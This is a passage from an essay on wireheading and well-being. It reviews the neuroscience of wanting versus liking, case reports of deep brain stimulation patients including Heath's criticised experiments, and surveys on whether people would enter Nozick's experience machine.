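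He was puzzled that the current made rats eat more at some sites, usually the ones where they pressed fastest. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports the same pattern in every animal whose electrode made it eat. Psychologists at the time thought of reward as relief from a drive such as hunger, so it was odd that rats would work so hard for a current that seemed to make them hungrier.

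### How Berridge and Robinson separated wanting from liking

One possible explanation is that the current makes food taste better. To test this, researchers need a measure of enjoyment that doesn't depend on how hard an animal will work. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, describe one in their review of three decades of research. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. An experimenter can run a sweet solution straight into a rat's mouth and watch its reaction. The rat doesn't have to seek the solution out, so its face can show that it likes the taste even if it wants nothing.

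*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how researchers used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions deep in the forebrain that are involved in motivation. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats when sugar reached their tongues. In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Robinson and Berridge, believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. If that were true, these rats should have stopped liking sugar.

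Two further results count against the idea that this was only a reflex, unrelated to how good the sugar was to the rat. After training that made the sweet taste aversive, the same kind of rats gaped at it and shook their heads. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their positive reactions to a different sweet taste. The rats still reacted according to the value of the food, although they would do nothing to get it.

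When the researchers then stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food, but their faces showed no more liking for it. This offers an answer to Olds's puzzle. A current that makes a rat eat may make it want food more without making it like the food more, and could likewise make it want the next burst of current.

Stimulation can even make rats want something painful. In a more recent experiment, researchers put rats near a rod that gave them mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after touching it once or twice. When the researchers paired it with optogenetic stimulation of the amygdala, a region that can activate the brain's wanting circuits, the rats repeatedly returned to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation doesn't increase liking, and the shocks remained unpleasant, so it would be a mistake to infer from the rats' effort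 that they found the rod pleasant.

Susana Peciña and Berridge reported in 2005 that injecting an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens made the rat show more signs of liking sugar. Berridge calls such spots "hedonic hotspots". In much of the surrounding tissue, the same drug made rats eat more without liking the sugar more.

Much classical brain stimulation may therefore have produced compulsion without contentment, particularly where it acted through dopamine. But the hotspots do produce liking, and experimenters can increase it, which is a reason not to conclude that all wireheading must fail in this way.

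These injections made rats enjoy sugar more, but a wireheading device would have to make people feel good without anything to enjoy, and keep doing so for years. A device that only amplified ordinary pleasures would be a different proposal, and might be more attractive because people would still need to seek out things to enjoy.

Neighbouring cells can have different effects when stimulated, so the results depend on more than where the electrode goes. *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* (Cole, Robinson and Berridge, 2018) found that mice worked intensely to activate cells with one type of dopamine receptor, D1, but were ambivalent about activating cells with another type, D2. *Nucleus accumbens D2-expressing neurons* (Requejo-Mendoza, Arias-Montaño and Gutierrez, 2025) found that activating the D2 cells increased self-stimulation and, at one frequency, reduced the mice's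 preference for sugar. The laser also disrupted the mice's licking, so this may not be another case of wanting without liking, because the mice may have found the sugar harder to drink.

### Why wanting can grow while liking stays the same

In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive sensitization theory of addiction, which is based on the difference between wanting and liking. When a vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks, the dopamine system becomes more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a syringe or a particular street. The person then wants the drug more and more without liking it more. This change can last for years after the person stops taking the drug, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over.

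Robinson and Berridge say the theory doesn't require people to enjoy their drugs less as the addiction develops. Some critics have assumed that it does, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking declining moderately. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which wanting increased over time among those who developed an alcohol disorder, while liking "remained high and stable".

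A wirehead who can't stop pressing the button could still enjoy every minute, so the compulsion alone can't be used to argue that wireheading fails to bring pleasure. Hedonists could then say that the compulsion does no harm in itself. An objection to it would have to appeal to the value of autonomy, which would bring us back to the argument about freedom.

People can also want a reward without noticing any pleasure from it. In one experiment described by Robinson and Berridge, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either, and often insisted that both were placebos and that they were choosing them equally. Yet they pressed the cocaine button more. If people can work for a reward they cannot feel, a rat's thousands of presses are weak evidence that the stimulation feels wonderful.

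Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory, and not everyone has accepted it. They quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if a loss of dopamine signalling dulled pleasure. But much of the evidence for separating wanting from liking comes from other laboratories. For example, people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of chocolate milkshakes. Some patients who take dopamine-replacement drugs start to crave far more than their prescribed dose, without necessarily liking the drugs more than other patients do.

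### Mice that stop and mice that carry on

Direct stimulation does not always take over an animal's behaviour. Optogenetic experiments show that not every animal keeps seeking it when punished for doing so. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, researchers trained mice to poke their noses into a hole to trigger bursts of laser light that activated dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. They then paired every third burst with a half-second shock to the feet, for an hour a day over three days.

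Some mice, which the researchers called "renouncers", quickly cut down on the laser, while others carried on despite the shocks. Both groups gave up at a similar point in a test that demanded more and more pokes for each burst, so the split did not simply reflect how hard the mice would work for the laser.

Some animals can therefore stop stimulating themselves, while others given the same stimulation apparently cannot. People differ in a similar way with drugs. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted. If a society offered everyone the same implant, some people might likewise be unable to stop using it. The mice that stopped were avoiding pain, though, and a painless device would give its users no such reason to stop.

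Another difference is that these animals, unlike the people in guaranteed contentment, had to do something for each burst of current, and the experimenters measured how much they would do. A machine that delivered the current automatically would make the lever unnecessary, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the craving. If the current acted mainly on wanting, its users might spend their lives in urgent desire with nothing to pursue.

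### What a rat's face leaves out

Even the evidence about liking is incomplete, because a rat may lick its lips without feeling anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that scientists cannot determine whether animals have feelings as well as reactions, and he assumes that their defensive states are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this a double standard, since nobody can be certain what another person feels either.

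I think Berridge is right that we can't expect certainty. But he also argues that people can have unconscious emotional reactions, which makes his rat experiments harder to interpret. In one study, thirsty volunteers were shown happy faces too briefly to notice them. Afterwards they drank more and were willing to pay more for the drink, though they reported no change in mood. If people can react positively without feeling better, rats presumably can too. Hedonists about well-being usually care about felt pleasure, so increasing a rat's "liking" in Berridge's sense may not be enough, on their view, to improve its well-being.

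These experiments are even further from measuring contentment, since a rat's reaction to a drop of sugar lasts only seconds and there is no reason to think that rats judge their lives as a whole. A rat that ignores its food also isn't giving up a career, a marriage or a plan for next year. Researchers can at least ask a person with an electrode what the current feels like and what they would give up to keep it.

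## Patients with electrodes in reward areas

People with electrodes in reward centres can say what the stimulation feels like, which Olds's rats could not. But almost all of these people have been patients, and most of them were choosing between stimulation and a severe illness. Their choice differs from that of people who would give up ordinary lives for guaranteed contentment.

In the modern method, called deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin near the collarbone. The philosopher Walter Glannon points out in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* (2009) that doctors can change the settings, switch the stimulator off or remove the electrodes, whereas surgery that destroys brain tissue is permanent.

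Electrical stimulation can change a person's mood at once. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who received stimulation near the nucleus accumbens during her operation. She became euphoric and smiled with only the side of her face opposite the active electrode. The effect ended when the stimulation stopped.

### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, stimulated patients' brains from the 1950s to the 1970s. One of his targets was the septal region, where Olds and Milner's rats had worked hard to receive current. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath reported in 1964 that stimulating this region had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees, but that none had reached orgasm. Heath's "septal region" included several structures, so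 it is hard to say which of them produced the arousal.

Researchers still disagree about whether septal stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation. Heath's finding fits either view, because sexual arousal is usually pleasant but is also an urge for something further, which these patients never got.

In 1970 Heath tried to change the sexual orientation of a 24-year-old gay man. He stimulated "pleasure sites" in the man's brain while the man watched pornography and spent time with a prostitute, according to proto.life's *the shocking thing about the brain* (2018). Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes that psychiatrists at the time officially classed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation". Heath was using pleasure to train the man to want what his doctors thought he should want, which is closer to the conditioning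 in *Brave New World* than to wireheading. Even a signed consent form would mean little from someone whose doctors had told him his desires were an illness.

Heath also tested LSD and the drug bulbocapnine, allegedly for the CIA, on African-American prisoners in Louisiana who did not know what he was giving them. Those experiments didn't involve electrodes, but they give good reason to doubt how freely his other subjects took part. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that professional and popular accounts praised the program for almost twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s.

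The lack of proper consent also weakens Heath's work as evidence, because patients who can't easily refuse an experiment may not feel able to tell the experimenter that it is unpleasant.

### The woman who controlled her own stimulator

In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and his colleagues described a middle-aged American woman with unbearable chronic pain. The science writer Lone Frank retells her story in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. Surgeons had put an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and given her a device to use when the pain was bad, with a current she could adjust.

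She soon noticed that the stimulation felt erotic, especially when she turned it up almost to full power and kept pressing the button. Over the next two years she often spent whole days doing this. She lost interest in her husband and children and neglected to wash. The stimulation gave her an irregular heartbeat several times, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Eventually her family pushed her to get help.

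She evidently got some pleasure from the stimulation at first. It is harder to know whether she still enjoyed it after two years or had come to want it far more than she liked it, as can happen with drugs.

Her case does show that controlling the switch is no guarantee of autonomy. It took other people's interference to get her to a hospital.

### The man who wanted to be a little happier

A 33-year-old German man had severe OCD and generalised anxiety, which electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had helped considerably. When the battery for the electrodes needed replacing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts. At each setting, the man rated his well-being and his anxiety out of ten.

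At one volt he rated his well-being at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At two volts the scores improved to 3 and 6. At four volts he broke into a huge smile, rated his happiness 10 and said he had no anxiety. He compared the feeling to being high on drugs. Five volts was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7 because the ecstasy felt almost out of control.

So more current was not always better, even for someone who enjoyed it. The two men settled on three volts, which left his happiness and anxiety roughly normal and didn't drain the battery too fast.

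The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the patient that people should have room for their mood to rise and fall, and should be able to experience good events as good.

By this reasoning, constant happiness is a drawback, because good news could not have cheered the man up if he had felt like a 10 every day. A hedonist would reply that the man wouldn't have needed cheering up, and that a constant 10 contains more pleasure than a normal mood with occasional good days. Synofzik's reason is stronger if moods are also useful, since a man who feels wonderful after losing his job may not look for another one.

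Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 article. They saw nothing necessarily unethical about using an electric current to make a person happier. However, they argued that nobody had shown it to be good for the person, and that it was expensive, at $20,000 for the equipment and at least $50,000 for the operation and hospital care. They also compared the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, which patients don't get to calibrate for themselves.

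Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right that the comparison with pacemakers is weak, because a cardiologist can tell from a monitor whether a pacemaker is working, while Synofzik had to ask his patient. But people can know how a setting feels now without knowing what it will do to their lives over the next six months, and this patient had tried four volts only briefly.

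The patient's request was modest, and he made it in a roughly normal mood, so it would be hard to dismiss it as an effect of the stimulation. He accepted the refusal and went home, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him. Frank wonders whether he found another doctor willing to make him happy.

### The woman whose doctor switched her happiness off

The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a newspaper in 2007 about a young woman his team had treated for OCD. Her compulsions didn't improve straight after the operation, but at one setting of the device she suddenly felt very happy. She begged him to leave it there. Denys apologised, told her his job was to get rid of her symptoms and not to make her happy, and switched it off. He thought it would be dangerous for doctors to start trading in happiness instead of relieving suffering.

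This is debatable as a rule about medicine. Doctors already perform procedures that don't treat a disease, such as cosmetic surgery, and they generally consider a patient's quality of life part of their job. Denys had a better reason in this case. His team had not yet found a setting that relieved the compulsions, and relieving them was the purpose of the risky, experimental treatment.

Whether the current had improved her life is a separate question. According to hedonism about well-being, it had, for as long as she felt happy. Someone who agrees with Nozick would want to know whether she could now hold down a job or see her friends, or whether her compulsions still filled the day and had merely stopped bothering her. But she knew the current was making her happy and that she still had her symptoms. If she thought it over and still judged her life to be better with the current on, it would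 be rather presumptuous to tell her she was wrong, especially if no other treatment worked.

Her request raises a problem that the German man's did not, because she made it while the current was lifting her mood. The stimulation might have changed what she valued as well as how she felt. Her doctors could test this by asking her again with the device off. If she gave the same answer, they would have little reason to doubt that the wish was her own. They still might not have to grant it, since a patient's right to refuse treatment does not entitle her to receive it.

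In both cases the doctor made the final decision. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, note that patients on medication can cut down or stop whenever they like, while patients with a stimulator depend largely on a doctor for its settings. Synofzik and Denys used this power cautiously, to withhold happiness, but someone else could use it to impose happiness on a patient who is just as dependent.

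### The Dutch patient who chose the psychiatric ward

The case that bears most directly on freedom is that of a man with Parkinson's disease, a brain disorder that makes it progressively harder to move. The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues described his case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small part of the brain that helps control movement. Three years later, when he was 62, the stimulation had made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and his doctors judged him mentally incompetent.

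When they adjusted the stimulation, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms came back so badly that he couldn't leave his bed. Leentjens and colleagues later explained that there had once been some margin between too little current and too much. The margin shrank as the disease progressed, until no setting gave him both movement and a sound mind.

The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but bedridden, or in a long-stay psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks such as dressing. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward, so they had him legally committed to a regional psychiatric hospital.

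The man lost his legal liberty when he was committed, and mania took away his capacity to make decisions about his money, his treatment and much else. He also lost the ability to change his mind, at least while the current was on. Glannon calls this a paradox, because the man used his autonomy to consent to a treatment that would remove it.

The reports don't show that he preferred happiness to freedom. Mania often feels good, but Glannon describes it as an unwanted side effect that the man accepted in order to move again, and calls the choice the lesser of two evils. Being able to get out of bed is also a kind of freedom. In the nursing home he would have kept his judgement but had very few ways to act on it, while on the ward he could act, within the limits of a locked institution, but could no longer judge well what to do. He was trading one part of freedom for another, and the option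 that let him move also relieved his suffering.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer interprets the case differently in *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013). She sees a conflict between autonomy and authenticity, the sense of being truly oneself, and thinks the man may have felt authentic during stimulation and alienated without it. If so, he gave up his competence in order to be the person he felt he really was.

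Nobody can tell which interpretation is right. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, criticises Kraemer's interpretation as speculative because it rests on her reading of the case, not on the patient's testimony. The same criticism applies to some of Glannon's claims, such as that the man's interest in how his life felt outweighed his interest in his wider values and commitments. The man may have wanted to move because he valued looking after himself, not only because being stuck in bed was miserable.

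Glannon compares the decision to an advance directive, in which people with early dementia, for instance, state how they want doctors to treat them later. But dementia destroys competence gradually and irreversibly, while this man lost his as soon as the stimulator was on and could regain it if doctors turned the current off. Glannon therefore thinks they had a duty to stop the stimulation from time to time and let him reconsider. If he competently refused such reviews in advance, they would have to respect that too.

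This safeguard could also be applied to guaranteed contentment. If a current stops people from weighing up their lives, someone could switch it off once a year and ask whether they want it back on. At each review, the Dutch patient would have had to decide while lying in bed, unable to move, and a wirehead would presumably have to decide after a sudden loss of bliss. Both would have a strong motive to say yes, though this doesn't make their answer irrational.

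Glannon contrasts the man with Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for many years but took nothing stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Their situations differed, since Freud could still get up and work, but their choices suggest that people vary a great deal in how much suffering they will bear to keep their minds clear.

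### How typical these patients are

The case of the woman with the thalamic electrode is enough to prove that a person can behave like Olds's rats. A good case report can also give evidence about causes. In Tübingen, Synofzik changed only the voltage, and the patient's mood changed with it.

Case reports don't show how many other patients had no remarkable reaction, and doctors are more likely to write up a patient who becomes manic than one who doesn't. Leentjens and colleagues warn of a serious risk of publication bias in this field, where doctors increasingly base new uses of the technique on case histories and small groups of patients.

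Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, cite an estimate that about 4 per cent of patients with subthalamic stimulation develop hypomania, a milder form of mania. Most patients have no complication that reduces their autonomy. When such complications occur, the current is not always the cause, since Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also make people impulsive. One man known for being stingy began gambling within a month of treatment, lost his house and attempted suicide three times. His urge to gamble stopped when doctors changed his medication and left the stimulator on. Two of the three researchers had received money or travel support from companies that make stimulators, which gave them some reason to favour the technique, but the gambler's recovery is hard to explain if the current alone was responsible.

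Better statistics would not settle whether the Dutch patient chose well. A future patient could learn from them how likely mania is, but he would still have to decide how bad it would be to lose his judgement.

### Whether relief from depression lasts

The best evidence on whether electrical stimulation can improve mood for years comes from patients with depression. In May 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a former nurse whose depression had resisted every treatment. They targeted a small area near the base of the brain that seemed to be overactive in depressed people. Nine volts at the electrode's first contact had no effect, but six volts at the next contact, half a millimetre higher, made her suddenly calm. She compared the feeling to seeing the first shoots after a long winter. It vanished when the doctors turned the current off.

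Mayberg told Nautilus that the lasting benefit came gradually over months and had nothing to do with euphoria. She thinks the current removes something painful rather than adding something pleasant, and brings patients "from minus 10 to 0". The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer disagrees with her about what depression is. He thinks the inability to feel pleasure is its central symptom, and he stimulates the brain's reward system to treat it.

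*Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Roet, Boonstra and colleagues, 2020) reviews trials of both approaches. Doctors usually say a patient has "responded" if their score on a standard depression scale falls by at least half. In Mayberg's first trial, four of six patients had responded after six months. In a study of the nucleus accumbens, five of 11 patients had responded after a year, and the improvement held until the last follow-up at four years. Most patients in another study, which stimulated Mayberg's target, stayed better for up to eight years.

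These results suggest that people don't simply get used to the current. But the patients and their doctors knew that the stimulator was on, and hope or close medical attention might account for some of the improvement. Trials that compared real with sham stimulation were less encouraging. In the largest trial of Mayberg's target, 20 per cent of the patients who received real stimulation responded over six months, compared with 17 per cent of those who received sham stimulation, and the sponsors stopped the trial early. A 16-week trial of another target in 30 patients also found no significant difference between real and sham stimulation.

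One trial had a better result, perhaps because its doctors spent up to a year adjusting the settings first. Ten of its 25 patients responded. Sixteen patients then spent about three weeks with the current on and about three weeks with it off, without knowing which was which. Their average depression score was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off. The whole group had averaged 22.2 before treatment, so the benefit seems to have disappeared almost completely within weeks after the current was turned off. Other patients have become more depressed when their batteries ran down. Even patients whose mood improves for years may still depend every day on a working device and the people who maintain it.

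The trials measured relief from depression, which is far from contentment. Patients in the successful trial still scored in the range for mild to moderate depression while the current was on. In an early study of the nucleus accumbens, overall scores improved, but the items closest to pleasure, such as the inability to feel, did not improve significantly. That study had only three patients, too few to rule out an effect on pleasure, but these trials do not prove that a current can keep people happy.

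These cases are more informative about autonomy. Beeker and colleagues argue that most severely depressed people can make a reasoned decision but can't carry it out. A man may sincerely want to get up, go to work and see his friends, but still spend all day in bed. If stimulation gives him back the energy to do what he wants, it makes him more autonomous. Some patients whose depression scores hardly improved still became more active, made new acquaintances or returned to part-time work.

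Patients still have to find something to do with that energy. One of Mayberg's patients, who used to have a drinking problem, went home after her operation and did nothing but wait for the electrodes to make her feel drunk or euphoric. Mayberg had to explain to her that no such feeling was coming and that she would have to fill her life herself.

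## Surveys on whether people would enter an experience machine

Healthy people rarely have electrodes implanted in their brains, so researchers have asked them about imaginary devices, usually versions of Nozick's experience machine. Most people refuse his original offer, as he predicted, but many accept when the wording changes.

### Who refuses the original offer, and why

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students. Each student read one of seven scenarios, made a choice and gave a reason for it. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

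Many of the reasons people gave for refusing had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick's machine, 34 per cent of those who refused ignored a condition of the scenario. They worried, for example, that the machine might not work properly. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had ruled out as a reason. Nine per cent thought that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a fair complaint about the 1974 version but not the 1989 one.

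Weijers also attributed 10 per cent of the refusals to an overactive imagination, because these students found the machine scary or unnatural. This seems unfair, since artificiality was one of Nozick's own objections, and students who shared it may have understood him correctly.

Philosophers, like laypeople, often fail to follow the thought experiment's instructions. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) gave several versions of it to both groups. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople failed to imagine the case as described. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Concern for family is a good reason to stay out of a real machine, but someone who stays out for that reason may still believe that the machine would have been better for them.

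Other surveys have found fewer refusals. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) describes a survey of 140 American adults on a paid online platform, who imagined that it was 2062 and that someone had offered them a permanent place in a machine. In the scenario, they had tried one before and found the experiences vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. The instructions were to ignore the effects on other people and assume that the machine always worked. 42 per cent accepted. The clearer instructions may have raised acceptance, but the offer was also better than Nozick's, since it included freedom from illness and disability, and the respondents, unlike those surveyed earlier, were not first-year students.

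### People who learn that they are already in a machine

The philosopher Felipe de Brigard devised a scenario in which you choose whether to leave an experience machine rather than whether to enter one. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes the scenario, in which a stranger comes to your door and tells you that scientists plugged your brain into the machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. You can return to your real life, or you can stay connected and have your memory of the conversation erased.

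De Brigard gave this choice to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 students for each of three versions. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent wanted to leave the machine when the man revealed nothing about the real life, 13 per cent when it was that of a prisoner in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and 50 per cent when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

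Writers sometimes quote the 13 per cent without mentioning the prison. The Internet Encyclopedia, for instance, gives it as the share of people who chose reality over the machine. The figure represents three students out of 24. The other 21 may have valued reality a great deal and still not wanted to spend their lives in a cell.

The Monaco result is more surprising. Presumably, anyone who cared only about pleasure or only about reality should have left for a millionaire's life, yet half of the students stayed. Students were no keener on Monaco than on a life they knew nothing about, as the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. In a follow-up, de Brigard told students that the life outside was "not at all like" the one they had experienced so far, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

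In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they have had so far, whether it is real or virtual. If so, their refusal to enter Nozick's machine isn't evidence that they value contact with reality.

### Is it a bias to prefer the life you have?

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes some of the evidence for it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then let them swap. Only about 10 per cent did. In another study, electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. One group had an expensive, reliable service and the other a cheap, unreliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination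 labelled as their own, and only 6 per cent wanted what the other group had.

Nozick's offer asks people to swap a life they know for one they don't, so status quo bias could make them refuse. The "reversal test", which Ord devised with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, can check for this by making the machine the status quo and reality the change. De Brigard's scenario does this, but *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that it doesn't remove the bias, which now favours the machine.

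In Weijers's survey, 84 per cent of students chose to stay in reality, while only 46 per cent of de Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when they knew nothing about the life outside. If people cared only about keeping what they had, these shares should be about equal. The gap suggests that reality attracts people for some further reason, though the comparison is rough because the groups and the wording differed.

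It is also doubtful that preferring one's own life is irrational. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) describes an alternative explanation from the philosopher Basil Smith, who argues that people reasonably want to keep things they value, such as their friends and their home. A student who leaves for Monaco loses everyone she knows, so refusing to go is different from refusing to swap a mug for a chocolate bar. Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries and stressed that leaving the machine would mean starting life anew, and 71 per cent chose to stay in it.

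Weijers's 2018 survey supports Smith's explanation. A second group of 101 people read the same offer, but were also told that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. The respondents would never have contact with these people again, but a machine would let them experience seeing enhanced versions of them. In this group 68 per cent accepted, compared with 42 per cent in the first. Much of the reluctance to enter the machine therefore seems to come from not wanting to leave particular people.

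The share who stayed out fell from 58 to 32 per cent, and Weijers infers from this that reality without one's existing relationships is only about half as valuable. That doesn't follow, because the number of people who prefer something doesn't measure how much they value it. A small change in value can change the choices of many people who were nearly undecided.

Weijers also found that people were more likely to accept the first offer if they had felt depressed in the past week or were interested in virtual reality. He tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and called the exercise "fishing", so these links could be due to chance. The link with depression is at least unsurprising, since unhappy people have less to lose.

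De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains the refusals by status quo bias, and adds that people may also be averse to risk. Risk aversion would be a sensible reason to refuse a device nobody has ever used, but a weaker reason to refuse guaranteed contentment, which by assumption carries no risk of unhappiness.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers's 2014 paper tried to remove the bias in both directions. Its main scenario concerns a stranger, Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, and 55 per cent picked the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82 students,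 but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the percentage better.)

Only 16 per cent had accepted Nozick's offer, so the new scenario raised acceptance by about 40 percentage points. Weijers's slides divide this increase into steps using two intermediate versions. Fixing problems in Nozick's scenario while still asking people about themselves added 16 points. Asking about a stranger added another 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added 12 more. This last step neutralises the status quo most directly, and it accounts for less than a third of the change.

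Weijers concludes that the Boris scenario doesn't give strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter. Rowland explains why a majority choosing the machine wouldn't show that hedonism is true. Boris would be much happier in the machine, and someone can believe that living in reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure is better. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

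Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, goes further and argues that answers to these scenarios are always calculations about trade-offs, not direct intuitions about what is valuable. That would explain why the answers change so much from one version to the next. It also means that each survey tests only one trade-off between reality and pleasure, and usually a vague one. Boris's experiences in the machine are "vastly more enjoyable", but nobody knows what the students took that to mean. The students also had only two options, and Stevenson objects that such surveys leave no room for people who don't know or who find the choice very close.

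### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers avoid the trade-off by comparing two lives with identical experiences. Crisp compares a real, autonomously chosen life with a life on a machine. The philosopher Eden Lin focuses on reality alone, comparing two lives that differ in how they relate to the world. Neither is the reader's present life, so status quo bias doesn't favour either one. Lin also needs to ask only which life is better, not whether anyone would plug in.

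Rowland turned this into a survey of 81 people on an online platform. They read about a version of Boris who had enjoyed both worlds equally and would be equally happy in either from then on. Seventy-three said he should choose the real life, and eight said he should choose the machine. Seven of those eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

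Rowland didn't let people answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia says this mistake severely undermines the study, but that is too harsh. If respondents had thought the lives equally good, they would presumably have split about evenly between the two boxes, and they didn't. Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

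A more serious difficulty is that respondents could choose reality without giving up any happiness, which *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) calls a freebie. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters. She should still choose the real life, because she loses no happiness by doing so and thinks there is a small chance that reality is worth something. She would give the same answer as someone who thinks reality is the most important thing in the world. Most of Rowland's respondents said that reality matters in itself, so they probably weren't just hedging. But the survey didn't measure how much happiness they would have given up for it.

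### Pills, and a machine for pure pleasure

The surveys described so far are about simulated lives, whereas a wirehead gets only the feeling. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared a machine with something closer to wireheading, an experience pill that changes only people's feelings. Twenty-nine per cent accepted the machine, 53 per cent accepted the experience pill, and 89 per cent accepted a third option, a pill that improves a person's overall functioning.

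People are used to pills and may find swallowing one less alarming than floating in a tank. But the pill also leaves much more of a person's life intact. Someone who takes it can still go to work, argue with her sister and decide to move house, and the functioning pill might even help her do these things. We would expect this order of preference from people who value directing their own lives, but people who value reality, or who dislike the idea of a tank, could easily give the same answers.

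Among these surveys, *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) describes the scenario closest to guaranteed contentment. Every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Inglis asked students at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and only 5.3 per cent said yes.

This figure is remarkably low, and most earlier samples came from English-speaking universities. It suggests that Western students aren't the only ones who reject artificial bliss, though one survey can't establish how attitudes differ between cultures. The wording may also have pushed people towards "no". Comparing the feeling to heroin brings addiction and squalor to mind, and some students may have imagined that endless pleasure without any events would be boring, which contradicts the description.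 The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that connecting everybody makes people think about morality as well as about what is good for each person. That isn't a defect when judging a whole future, because anyone choosing between futures has to consider more than their own well-being.

### Why the surveys don't measure freedom against happiness

Inglis's students might have rejected her future because nobody in it is free. They might also have missed friendship, knowledge, achievement or children, since her machine eliminates all of these. The same problem affects the other surveys. Someone who refuses an experience machine keeps the real world, the people they know and the power to decide what to do next, and a ticked box doesn't show which of these they wanted.

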